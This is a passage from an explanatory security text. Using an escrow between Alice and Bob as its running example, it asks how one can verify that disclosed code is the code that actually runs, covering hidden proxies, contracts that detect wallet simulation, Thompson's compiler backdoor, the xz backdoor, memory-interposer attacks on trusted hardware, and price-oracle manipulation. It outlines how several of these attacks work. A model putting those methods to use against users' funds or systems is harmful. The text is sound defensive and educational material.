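Researchers at the security company Venn raised the alarm on 8 July. Dedaub found dozens of affected contracts on several blockchains, with at least tens of millions of dollars potentially at risk. Repairing one project could have warned the attacker, so the rescuers spent 36 hours contacting the others and carried out most of the rescues at about the same time. Some hidden proxies blocked any transfer of more than 90 per cent of the balance, and one project, Pendle, lost small amounts while moving its funds. The rescuers prevented most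 of the possible losses.

Etherscan marked the contracts already identified and planned to correct the display. But on 16 September an attacker used the same method on USPD, a project that issues a token meant to hold its value against the dollar. Rekt's *USPD* recounts that the hidden proxy stayed inactive for 78 days while Etherscan showed the audited code. On 4 December the attacker created 98 million USPD and took 232 stETH, a token that represents deposited ether. The security firm Halborn valued the stETH at about $1 million. Nethermind's *CPIMP Attack* explains that audits often miss this attack because the code they examine is correct and the fault lies in how the developers put it on the blockchain.

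In these cases, outsiders deceived the developers as well as the users. But Alice could install a hidden proxy in her own escrow and claim to be another victim when the deposit vanished on day 2. Bob would find it hard to prove otherwise.

### Contracts that recognise a simulation

Many people never read the code and rely instead on their wallet, the software that holds their keys and signs their transactions. Before a user signs, the wallet can run the transaction on its own copy of the blockchain and show what the user would pay and receive.

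The formal results on simulation assume that a program cannot detect that it is being simulated. Zengo's *Web3 Transaction Simulation White Paper* (2025), from a wallet maker, shows how that assumption failed. A contract can read the address of the current block's producer. A simulation has no such producer, so some wallets set the address to zero. Zengo's researchers wrote a contract that paid the user generously if the address was zero and otherwise kept the user's money. Coinbase's wallet predicted that a user who sent about 10 cents would get about $30 back, but on the real blockchain the user got nothing. Several other products had similar faults, and most of the suppliers fixed them quickly.

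Realistic values remove that clue, but an accurate simulation can still be out of date by the time the user signs. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a website that offered visitors a tiny payment, which the wallet's simulation correctly showed. The attackers then changed the contract's data. When the victim signed about 30 seconds later, the same transaction emptied the wallet of 143.45 ether, or about $461,000. Scam Sniffer, which sells protection against such fraud, recommends that wallets repeat the simulation just before the user signs. That leaves the attacker less time, though the contract's data can still change between the last simulation and the transaction's execution.

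### Why an honest owner may want these powers

An honest owner may need the power to make repairs, as the hours-for-days mistake in the escrow showed. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) notes that programming errors have locked millions of dollars in ether in broken contracts. An owner who can freeze an account may be able to stop a thief from selling stolen tokens, and one who can pause a contract can limit the damage while programmers repair it.

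However, the code that makes a contract upgradeable can itself be faulty. OpenZeppelin, which publishes code that many contracts reuse, once had to deal with a flaw in its code for upgradeable contracts. The flaw could not affect contracts without an upgrade mechanism. OpenZeppelin's *UUPSUpgradeable Vulnerability Post-mortem* describes how the company searched several blockchains for affected contracts and sent the repairs itself. On Ethereum it used a private channel so that automated traders could not act before the repair.

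Developers have found several compromises between an all-powerful owner and a contract that nobody can repair. One is the timelock, which delays the owner's changes. It protects users only if somebody is watching, users can leave in time, and the delay applies to every power that could hurt them. It also delays urgent repairs and may reveal the flaw to attackers. Many projects therefore delay upgrades but allow the contract to be paused immediately.

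But the pause needs limits too. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) warns that an owner who loses the key during a pause can leave everyone's tokens stuck. In the escrow, if a pause stopped payments to Bob but not refunds to Alice, she could break the agreement, pause the contract until day 30 and collect her deposit. A public exit period has the same weakness if the owner can pause withdrawals while it runs.

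Another compromise is to require several signatories, say three out of five. If each key has an independent 10 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 0.9 per cent. This calculation does not apply if Alice holds three of the keys herself. A blockchain address does not show who controls it, and Chen and colleagues found that fraudsters on Solana spread their tokens over many accounts to look like separate investors.

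Honest signatories can also all make the same mistake. OpenZeppelin's (2026) review of 2025 includes the theft of $1.4 billion from a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. The wallet required several signatures, and the attackers got them by making a malicious transaction look routine on the signatories' screens.

A contract between two people can use a simpler arrangement, in which any change needs both Alice's signature and Bob's. They can then repair an honest mistake together, and Alice can't change the contract on her own to free her deposit. However, Bob can refuse a repair that she needs, or demand money for his consent. Collecting every holder's signature isn't practical for a token with thousands of holders, so they have to settle for advance notice of changes, a way to withdraw, and signatories they have some reason to trust.

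## Compilers that insert what the source does not say

Even if nobody can change Alice's escrow after she publishes it and Bob understands every line, the escrow can still release the deposit early if the compiler produces an executable that behaves differently from the source code. Bob can't rule this out by reading the compiler's source code, because the compiler he runs is itself an executable that an earlier compiler produced.

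Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in June 1974, in a security review of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so a trap hidden in the compiler could survive recompilation. Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, made the idea famous in his Turing Award lecture of October 1983. In the printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software might matter more than trusting claims about the program.

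### A compiler that corrupts its successors

Thompson built up the attack in three steps. He began with a program that prints its own source code. In Python, two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program. The second prints the template with a quoted copy of the template in place of `%r`, so the output is the same two lines.

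Next, Thompson showed that a compiler's executable can contain information that its source code no longer states. C programmers write `\n` for a line break, which the computer stores as the number 10. Whoever first adds this feature to a compiler has to write the number out:

```
first version:   if next == 'n':  c = 10
later version:   if next == 'n':  c = '\n'
```

Once the first version is installed, it can compile the later version, because it already translates `\n` as 10. From then on, every executable of the compiler contains the number 10, even though the compiler's source code doesn't.

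Thompson made two changes to the compiler's source code. The first makes the compiler add a secret password to the login program when it compiles that program. The second makes it insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. This second change needs the trick from the Python example, because the inserted text has to include a copy of itself. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the result and restores the clean source code.

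| Source code | Compiler used | Resulting executable |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler with the two changes | Clean | Corrupted compiler |
| Clean compiler | Corrupted | Corrupted compiler |
| Clean login program | Corrupted | Login program with a secret password |
| Next clean version of the compiler | Corrupted | Corrupted compiler |

A compiler like this could look for the line `if today >= deadline:` in Alice's escrow and translate it as if the deadline were 2. Her published text would be correct, but she would get her 100 back on day 2. If Bob compiled the text himself with the same compiler, he would get the same bad executable. Etherscan's verification would also pass if it used that compiler.

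### Thompson's original code

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, the programmer who thought the reaction to Trojan Source was excessive, asked for it that September and then published it with a commentary, *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023).

The attack consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It changes a program's text line by line as the compiler reads it. In the login program, at the line that encrypts the typed password, it adds code that also accepts the password "codenih". It identifies the compiler's own source code by a few distinctive lines and inserts a copy of itself there. If a programmer has the compiler print the text at this stage instead of translating it, the attack does nothing.

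Cox ran the code on a simulated Unix system of the 1970s. The clean compiler took up 10,724 bytes and the corrupted one 12,918. He installed the corrupted one, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source code, and logged in as the administrator with the secret password. He also wrote a version of the attack for the modern Go compiler, and the attack still worked after he restored the clean source code and rebuilt the compiler from it. Cox was surprised at how small and simple the attack was.

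Thompson had tried it on real colleagues, probably in 1975, by inducing another group at Bell Labs to copy the corrupted compiler. They noticed that the compiler grew whenever it compiled itself, because a bug in Thompson's code added a byte each time. They experimented with it until the corruption stopped copying itself. According to Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, Thompson was not sure whether they ever realised what had been going on. The version that Cox published doesn't have the bug, so Bob can't rely on growth to reveal a corrupted compiler.

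### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

In 1998 Henry Spencer posted a few sentences on how to detect such an attack. Wheeler developed the idea, named it diverse double-compiling, and made it the subject of his 2009 doctoral dissertation.

Suppose Bob has a suspect compiler C and its source code S, and C's supplier says that C came from compiling S with an earlier copy of the same compiler. Bob gets a second compiler, T, from an unrelated supplier.

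1. He compiles S with T and gets an executable X. Its bytes will differ from C's, because T chooses different machine instructions, but X should behave as S describes.
2. He compiles S again, this time with X, and gets Y.
3. He compares Y with C, bit for bit.

If C does only what S specifies, X and C must produce the same output from the same input. C reproduces itself when it compiles S, so X must also produce C from S, and Y is identical to C. If C contains Thompson's attack, its extra instructions came from neither S nor T, so Y lacks them and the comparison fails. With the compilers that Cox ran, Y should be 10,724 bytes long, compared with 12,918 for C.

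Compiling S with C alone would not have exposed the attack, because a corrupted compiler reproduces itself exactly. It is still a useful first test, because if C can't reproduce itself, Bob has the wrong source code or settings, and the longer check will fail whether or not C is corrupted.

T can be slow and lack most features, because it only has to compile one program. It can be malicious, as long as its hidden code doesn't affect this compilation. If Bob thinks any one compiler has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted and treats the two as independent, the chance that both are corrupted is 1 in 10,000. Even then, the files differ unless both compilers insert the same thing. Bob can also choose T after Alice has done her work, so she would have to corrupt every compiler he might pick. If he switched to T for everything, he would again be relying on a single unchecked compiler.

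### What Wheeler proved

Wheeler's formal proof covers both a match and a mismatch between Y and C. If they match, C corresponds to S. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the check or the files, and that T translates S correctly, including any nonstandard language features S uses.

He also proved that an untampered compiler will always match, under further assumptions. The compiler that S describes must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, and S must not depend on anything that the language leaves undefined. A mismatch therefore shows that at least one assumption has failed, but not which one. The cause could be a backdoor or merely a date stored in the file.

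A match lets Bob learn what the compiler does by reading S, but S may still be bad. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio. In 2016, programmers caught it quietly adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. His method would not normally detect such additions.

An attacker could also put Thompson's two changes into the source code of version 2 of the compiler and remove them from version 3. Version 2 would then corrupt version 3, even though version 3's source code is clean. If version 2 is supposed to have compiled version 3, Bob has to use version 2's source code in the first step, so the final comparison will succeed. He would find the attack only by reading the source code of both versions.

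### The demonstrations, and their false alarms

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. Two were small Lisp compilers by another researcher, one clean and one containing a version of Thompson's attack. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source code. The check found a match for the clean compiler but not for the corrupted one, and the bytes that differed showed that the corrupted compiler looked for a login program.

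The other two compilers had no backdoor, but both failed the test at first. One was tcc, a small C compiler, and Wheeler took a long time to find the cause. A known bug made tcc use longer instructions than necessary when it compiled itself. It also stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes and left the last two holding whatever was already in memory. Neither fault changed what the compiler did, and the files matched once Wheeler had worked around both.

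For GCC, Wheeler used Intel's C compiler as the second compiler. According to GCC's instructions, the build process rebuilt everything at each stage, but in fact it copied one library from the previous stage, so the finished compiler contained code produced by two different compilers. Wheeler forced the build to recreate that library and got an exact match. He had first hoped to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built that copy. Such details matter because even the name of the folder where GCC is compiled ends up in the executable.

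Bob should therefore expect false alarms. If Alice's compiler failed the check, she could blame an unrecorded setting, and he might need weeks to find out whether she was right.

Apart from his own experiments, Wheeler knows of one use of the method on a working system. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, rebuilt it on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical results each time. He welcomes this but notes that the three Linux systems share many components and three of the rebuilds used the same family of compilers. My figure of one in 10,000 would not apply here.

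### Reproducible builds

Bob usually receives an executable that someone else compiled. He can check it by compiling the published source code and comparing the two executables, but only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce the same bytes. Many builds aren't reproducible because the compiler stores the time, the user's name or a folder name in the executable. Cox had this problem with Thompson's code, where two copies of the corrupted compiler differed only because they contained different source file names.

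Debian, another version of Linux, aims to make all its packages reproducible, and Fedora has a similar project. Yocto, which produces Linux systems for devices, tests every build automatically. Cox and his colleagues published programs for checking the Go compiler and used them to verify the copy that comes with Ubuntu without running Ubuntu.

Phone apps are harder to check. Telegram publishes instructions for comparing its app with the source code, but Apple encrypts the apps in its store, so an iPhone owner has to jailbreak the phone to get at the executable. When a build can't be reproduced exactly, Wheeler suggests checking that the differences are harmless, such as a date or an extra file that the program never uses. This is less work for developers, but the checker has to judge which differences are harmless.

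A reproducible build protects Bob if someone swapped or altered the executable after compiling it, but not against Thompson's attack, because everyone who rebuilds the program with the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted result. The protection also depends on someone comparing the executable with a rebuilt copy, and Cox wrote in 2023 that "approximately no one checks" whether the executables that Linux users download match the source code.

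### Starting from a seed that people can read

Another defence is to avoid depending on any large executable that nobody has read. A bootstrappable build starts from a seed, a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte. The seed builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next one, and so on up to a modern compiler.

GNU Mes is one link in such a chain. Its version 0.22 helped halve the amount of unreadable code that the build of the Guix operating system starts from. The builder-hex0 project has removed the need to trust a ready-made operating system during the first steps. Its developers can build a simple Unix-like kernel, the core of an operating system, from a seed in hexadecimal digits and use that kernel to build a C compiler. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau described a reproducible C toolchain that starts from the POSIX shell, the standard command interpreter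 on Unix-like systems.

These chains complement Wheeler's method, which can check any executables that remain at the start of a chain. The Go developers chose a less ambitious version of the same idea. Each Go compiler is built by an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C. No version has to compile itself, so anyone can rebuild the series from Go 1.4 and check the current executable, though they still have to trust a C compiler to build Go 1.4.

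Checking the compiler does not rule out sabotaged hardware. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor that a single employee at a chip factory could produce. Wheeler thinks his method could extend to chips, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files, and manufacturers often keep the real layout secret even from the chip's designers.

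### The xz backdoor

Attackers can usually get by without a self-reproducing compiler. In 2015 somebody persuaded developers to download a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, and the copy put malicious code into their iPhone apps. The security company FireEye estimated that it affected more than 4,000 apps. The attack on xz, a compression program that many Linux systems include, did not need a corrupted compiler.

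Andres Freund noticed in early 2024 that logging in to his test systems over SSH, a common method of remote access, was using too much processor time. He traced the problem to xz and reported on 29 March, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), that someone had put a backdoor into the project itself. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two affected versions to late February and 9 March.

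Most of the malicious code was in xz's public repository, disguised as two compressed test files. Patrakov (2024), in *Re*, pointed out that one had a name suggesting it was corrupt on purpose. A compression program needs test files like these, and nobody can read their contents at a glance. But Freund found that another part of the backdoor existed only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source code that Linux distributors download and compile. Somebody could therefore read the repository, miss the attack, and then get it by compiling the archive.

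A reproducible build from the archive would have given the same backdoored program every time. Comparing the archive with the repository would have been useful, but it would have needed care because archives often contain automatically generated files that the repository lacks. If Alice publishes one copy of her escrow for people to read and another for people to compile, Bob should read the copy he will compile.

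### The Vyper fault

Vyper is an alternative to Solidity for writing smart contracts. In July 2023 attackers stole millions of dollars from contracts because the Vyper compiler had wrongly translated a protection that was correct in the source code. There is no sign that anybody planted the error.

The protection was a lock. When a contract sends ether to another contract, it pauses while the recipient's code runs. The recipient can use the pause to call the first contract again before that contract has updated its records. To prevent this, a programmer can put a lock on each function that needs protection:

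```
@nonreentrant("lock")
withdraw():   pay the caller, then update the records

@nonreentrant("lock")
deposit():    ...
```

Both functions name the same lock, so nobody should be able to start either while the other is running. But three versions of the compiler gave every function its own lock, whatever name the programmer wrote. An attacker in the middle of a withdrawal couldn't start a second one but could make a deposit while the records were still wrong.

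According to the Vyper team's post-mortem, the developers introduced the error while fixing another bug. Version 0.2.14 stored locks in locations that other data also used, and a user reported that the locks were failing their tests. While fixing this in version 0.2.15, the developers removed the check that made functions with the same lock name share one lock. None of their tests tried to enter one function from another. The compiler's summary of storage locations did not reveal the error either, because in version 0.3.0 it listed only one location for each lock name.

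The developers fixed the fault after about four months, in version 0.3.1, and added the missing test. When they made the first correction, they described the fault as wasted storage that did not affect what programs do. Nobody warned the people who had already published contracts, and those contracts kept their faulty code.

On 30 July 2023 attackers used the fault to drain several liquidity pools at the exchange Curve. Behnke put the theft at about $70 million, or $52 million after subtracting what friendly hackers rescued using the same fault. The security firm Ancilia counted more than 450 contracts compiled with the affected versions, according to The Chain Bulletin's *Curve exploited for 41m due to Vyper vulnerability*. Thieves could exploit only those that sent money before updating their records and had a second function relying on the same lock. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* (2023)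 describes how researchers confirmed the cause by examining the compiler's output while others still blamed a different kind of re-entry.

Wheeler's method would not have caught this fault. The mistake was in the compiler's source code, so a compiler binary built faithfully from that source would have passed. A reproducible build would have passed too. A test on the compiled contract that tried to make a deposit during a withdrawal could have caught the fault. Compilers with correctness proofs aim to rule out this kind of error.

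A dishonest author can exploit an accidental bug in a compiler. In 2015 Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr showed how innocent-looking code could put a backdoor into sudo, a program that lets Unix users act as administrator, if it was compiled with a compiler that had a particular bug. Wheeler considers such backdoors hard to detect, though more fragile than Thompson's. Alice could do the same by choosing an old compiler version for her escrow and writing a line that it mistranslates. If Bob found out, she could say that she hadn't heard about the bug. Bob should ask which version she used, look up its known bugs, and test the executable as well as the source code.

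## Proving that the disclosed program is the one running

Suppose Bob has read Alice's escrow program, compiled it with a compiler he trusts and tested the result. Alice can still run a different program on her own computer, with a deadline of 2 instead of 30, and collect her 100 on day 2. Bob needs evidence of which program is running, which could come from a processor that signs a statement about the program it loaded, a mathematical proof that the results are correct, or many machines that all repeat the calculation.

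### Remote attestation

Some server processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory where a program can run and which even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In remote attestation, the processor sends a report of what it has loaded to someone elsewhere.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain AMD's version, which protects a whole virtual machine, meaning a simulated computer with its own operating system. For the escrow, the exchange could go like this:

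1. Bob builds the virtual machine from Alice's published files and works out what fingerprint it should have.
2. Alice loads her copy. A small separate processor on the AMD chip goes through the initial memory page by page and calculates the fingerprint:

```
for each page, in order:
    fingerprint = hash(fingerprint, hash(page contents),
                       address, type, permissions)
```

3. Bob sends the escrow a random number.
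4. The escrow creates an encryption key and asks the small processor for a report that includes Bob's number and a hash of the public half of the key.
5. The small processor signs the report with a key derived from fuses set when AMD made the chip.
6. Bob checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with his own. His random number shows that the report is not an old one. He also checks that debug mode is off, because it would let the host read the protected memory.
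7. Bob uses the escrow's key to encrypt whatever he sends it.

Each fingerprint goes into the next, so changing one byte or loading two pages in a different order changes the final value.

The fingerprint covers only what the machine loads at the start. Asad and colleagues note that it leaves out files the program later reads from a disk and code it downloads. Alice could publish a harmless program that fetches its payment rules from her website every morning, and the report would still be correct on all thirty days. Bob therefore has to confirm that the program he approved never runs anything unmeasured. The host can also switch the machine off at any time. If Alice does so after a breach, Bob doesn't get paid, though the escrow can't pay her either.

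Even with a perfect report, Bob still relies on AMD to have built the chip honestly, kept its signing keys safe and written firmware without exploitable flaws. He also relies on whoever houses the machine not to tamper with it physically. That means trusting Alice if the machine is in her office rather than in a large data centre, whose operator has no interest in the deposit.

### Reading and changing the memory

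In 2025 researchers showed that attackers can violate this last assumption very cheaply. Their attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but the interposer can record the encrypted data or interfere with it.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe an attack that steals the signing keys. The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. When the processor signs something, the secret key determines which table entries it looks up. The attackers first recorded the ciphertext of each entry, then watched which entries the processor fetched and worked out the key from a single signature.

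The attack worked on fully updated Intel machines. With a stolen key, an attacker could sign reports for programs that ran without any protection. With such a key, Alice could run her two-day escrow on an ordinary computer and send Bob a signed report with the fingerprint of the thirty-day version.

Researchers have published at least four attacks of this type since 2025:

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory | Effect |
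|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Breaks attestation on Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | DDR4 | Redirects protected addresses on SGX and SEV-SNP, so that the attacker can corrupt or replay memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Steals Intel's attestation keys, and signing keys from a program under SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | DDR5 | Gives a rogue virtual machine on Intel TDX the fingerprint of a trusted one |

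The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek. Those for Battering RAM come from The Hacker News (2025) and KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work. DDR5 is the newer type of server memory. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and that theirs needed only second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) suits Alice best. It exploits the fact that the processor can't tell whether the encrypted data it reads back is current. An interposer makes the memory discard a write, so the processor keeps using the old data. The attackers did this when Intel's firmware tried to blank a table that controls access to memory. The entries they had prepared stayed in the table and let them write to any address. They then replaced the stored fingerprint of their own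 virtual machine with that of a legitimate one, and Intel's firmware put the false fingerprint into a valid report.

An attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the board. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones only read data. The researchers have published the designs and the code. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's chips is more limited.

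### The makers' replies and what Bob can do

AMD and Intel do not dispute these findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a response to TEE.fail, says that AMD plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day, also treats such attacks as out of scope. SC Media reports that both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

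That position is consistent but of little use to Bob. The makers designed these products for data centres, where the customer trusts the operator to guard the building. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain projects instead use them so that nobody has to trust the operator, and let anyone with a valid report join from anywhere. Alice's escrow would be another such case if she owned the machine.

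A fix is unlikely soon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption of existing processors with an update. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Bob's best option is to insist on a machine in a guarded data centre that has no ties to Alice. Some projects now check a machine's location or accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings.

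A guarded building doesn't stop a purely software attack. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host forge AMD's reports. As Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains, the host misdirects the chip's internal memory traffic while the machine starts up, so the protection is never set up, although the chip reports that it was. The attack worked every time, and AMD treated this one as a fault and listed firmware updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another software attack that misdirects the chip's internal traffic and forges reports. Bob should check the firmware version in the report, but he still has to trust the host if someone finds the next such flaw before AMD does.

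Step 7 also has a problem. The report includes a hash of the escrow's key so that Bob can be sure the machine he checked is the one he is talking to. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none of them stopped an attack in which the client checks a genuine server and then sends its data to a malicious one. Alice could keep one honest escrow running for Bob to check and divert his reports of a breach to another machine.

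### Proofs of execution

A zero-knowledge virtual machine removes the need to trust the hardware. Alice can run the escrow on any computer, and the system produces a short proof that a program with a specific fingerprint produced a certain output from certain inputs. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof need not reveal the private inputs, so the escrow could examine confidential documents and Bob would learn only the verdict.

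To make the proof, the system records every step of the run and translates the machine's rules into equations. One equation might require the result of an addition to equal the sum of the two numbers. The equations all hold only if every step followed the rules. The system then encodes the record so that a single false step would corrupt most of it, and a few random checks are enough to expose a cheat. Bob can verify the proof in a fraction of a second without repeating the run.

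Common estimates from 2025 put the work of making the proof at ten thousand to a million times that of running the program, though this overhead was falling fast. An ordinary computer executes an Ethereum block in under a second. In October 2025 the company Brevis reported that 64 high-end graphics cards could prove nearly every block within the twelve seconds before the next one.

This overhead hardly matters for the escrow, because if the daily check takes 10,000 instructions, a millionfold overhead makes it ten billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. The overhead is a serious problem if the program contains a large neural network. A network that needs a trillion operations per word would need 10¹⁸ with the same overhead, which would take nearly three hours per word on a chip that does 10¹⁴ a second. Specialised proof systems for neural networks reduce the overhead considerably.

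The guarantee holds only if the proof system is sound. In 2025 RISC Zero, which makes a widely used system of this kind, disclosed that version 2.0 lacked one of the necessary equations. When an instruction combined two stored numbers, a dishonest prover could make the machine use the second number in place of the first. Suppose the escrow subtracts the deadline, day 30, from today's date and pays Alice if the result is zero or more. On day 2 it should get 2 − 30 = −28, but Alice could prove that the program had calculated 30 − 30 = 0 and collect the deposit. Bob could not have found the fault by reading the escrow's code, because the mistake was in the equations that describe the machine. RISC Zero corrected it in version 2.1.

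A proof also doesn't force Alice to run the program. If the result is bad for her, she can keep it to herself, or run the program on other inputs until she gets a result she likes. The deposit therefore has to be held, usually in a smart contract, so that it is released only in return for a valid proof about agreed inputs.

### Execution by many machines

On a blockchain such as Ethereum, thousands of computers run the same contract on the same inputs and compare the results. If Alice changes the escrow on her own machine, the other computers reject her result and the deposit does not move. To replace the program, she would have to corrupt a majority of the computers.

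One person can run a thousand machines, so Ethereum counts votes by the ether each voter has deposited, not by the number of machines. A block becomes final when voters with two-thirds of the deposits approve it. Even those voters can't force a false result on someone who runs a full copy of the software and checks each block. Bob's own machine would reject a payment to Alice on day 2. But he would then be following a version of the ledger that most other people had abandoned, where his 100 might not be worth much.

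Most of Ethereum's users did this openly in 2016, after an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and took about 3.6 million ether. They adopted new software that moved the money to a refund contract, although the program's own rules didn't allow it. The minority that refused kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. Alice could never organise this for a deposit of 100, so a smart contract is the strongest of the three answers for Bob. Its drawbacks are that everyone can see the contract's data and that thousands of machines have to repeat every step, which rules out large programs.

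### Equipment that the other side may have built

Arms inspectors faced a version of this problem long before cloud computing. In the warhead inspections that the 2015 Underhanded C Contest imitated, the inspector may have to rely on equipment that the host country built. After a device has measured a real warhead, it may hold secrets about the design, so the host won't let it leave and the inspector can't take it apart. The inspector's task of establishing that a device is genuine and does what it should is called authentication.

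The usual answer is random selection. The host supplies ten identical units. The inspector picks five at random, takes them home and dismantles them, and the two sides use one of the others for the inspection. If one unit is corrupt, it escapes dismantling with probability one half. If five are corrupt, they all escape only if the inspector picks exactly the five good ones. There are 252 ways to pick five units out of ten, so the probability of this is 1 in 252.

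A cheating host also needs the corrupt unit to be the one in use. If the inspector also picks the unit to be used at random, a single corrupt unit succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/5, or 10 per cent. Corrupting more units lowers the host's chance of success, to about 9 per cent with two and to the same 1 in 252 with five. The host therefore does best to corrupt only one, which gives it a 10 per cent chance of success and a 50 per cent risk of exposure.

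These figures assume that dismantling a unit always reveals the sabotage. Reverse engineering a modern chip means removing it layer by layer and comparing billions of components with a design that the maker may not disclose. This is one reason some researchers prefer very old processors. If the inspector's method can't detect a particular alteration, the host can put it in all ten units, and the inspector will miss it even after dismantling five.

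Blind purchase makes sabotage harder. The inspector, or both sides together, buys ordinary parts from a randomly chosen shop without telling the seller what they are for, so a saboteur would have to corrupt a large part of the shop's stock. Bob could buy the escrow's server this way. This would protect him against a machine that Alice had prepared, but not against a weakness that every processor of that model shares. He would also have to guard the machine afterwards, since an interposer takes only minutes to install.

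### A second agent

Even if Bob knows for certain that the published escrow is running on an honest machine, Alice may still have another way to reach the money. If the escrow controls the deposit with a secret key that she created before loading the program, she can keep a copy and withdraw the 100 on day 2 while the genuine escrow runs undisturbed. Bob can prevent this by requiring the program to create the key inside the protected memory. A smart contract avoids the problem for assets on its own blockchain, because the contract holds them and no private key can move them.

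No comparable remedy exists when the promise concerns Alice's conduct. If she publishes a program that will cooperate with Bob, attestation can show him that this program ran, but not that she has no second program, on a machine he doesn't know about, that will defect for her, or that she won't defect herself. Arms inspectors have the same difficulty, because even a perfect measurement of every warhead a country presents can't show whether it has hidden others.

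## Inputs that the committing party can manipulate

Suppose Alice's genuine escrow runs as a smart contract and she has no key to the deposit. The program still depends on outside sources for the date and the breach report, so if she controls either one, she can defeat the commitment even though every line of code works correctly. If she controls the clock, she can set it to day 30 on day 2 and collect her 100. If she controls the breach report, she can break the agreement, block the report, and collect on day 30.

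### How a program gets its facts

A smart contract can't fetch outside facts, such as the contents of a web page. The computers that run it have to agree on the result, and they might not if each one fetched the page at a different moment. Somebody therefore has to record the fact on the blockchain first, and the contract reads that record.

The oracle that supplies the fact may be a single company that signs its reports, a group of reporters whose answers a program combines, or a vote among token holders. It may also be another contract, such as an exchange whose records show an asset's current price.

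The date is fairly safe from manipulation on a large blockchain, because every block carries a timestamp and Ethereum's rules give the block's producer almost no choice about it. A breach of the commitment is harder to report, because someone usually has to judge whether it happened. The best-documented manipulations concern prices, which determine how much lending contracts pay out, and an attacker who can change the price itself doesn't need to falsify the price report.

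### Moving a price

Many blockchain exchanges use the constant-product rule. A pool holds x coins and y dollars, and anyone may swap one for the other as long as x × y stays fixed (ignoring fees). The price of a coin is y/x. Here is what happens if somebody pays 2,000,000 dollars into a pool that already holds that much:

| | Coins (x) | Dollars (y) | x × y | Price (y/x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 | 2,000 |
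| After | 500 | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 | 8,000 |

The number of dollars in the pool doubles, so the number of coins has to halve, and the buyer takes out 500 coins. The pool's price is now $8,000 per coin, although people still trade the coin for $2,000 everywhere else.

Suppose a lending contract reads its price from this pool and lends 75 per cent of the value of a borrower's deposit. It values the 500 coins at 4,000,000 and lends 3,000,000. The borrower never repays and is 1,000,000 ahead. The lender loses 2,000,000, because it paid out 3,000,000 and holds coins worth 1,000,000. The other 1,000,000 of the lender's loss goes to whoever first sells coins to the pool at the inflated price.

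The borrower's coins serve the same purpose as Alice's deposit. They are supposed to make repayment the better choice, but stop doing so once the loan is worth more than the coins. With a 75 per cent limit, that happens when the oracle overstates the price by more than a third. *Ormer* (2024), a paper on manipulation-resistant price oracles, describes the same kind of attack and attributes the loss to an oracle that fails to smooth out a sudden jump in price.

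Moving the price costs more in a larger pool. To multiply the price by m, a buyer has to pay in y(√m − 1) dollars, where y is the pool's dollar balance before the trade. In the example, m is 4 and the cost is 2,000,000 dollars. The same price change in a pool with a hundredth of the money would cost only 20,000 dollars.

### Flash loans and the attack on bZx

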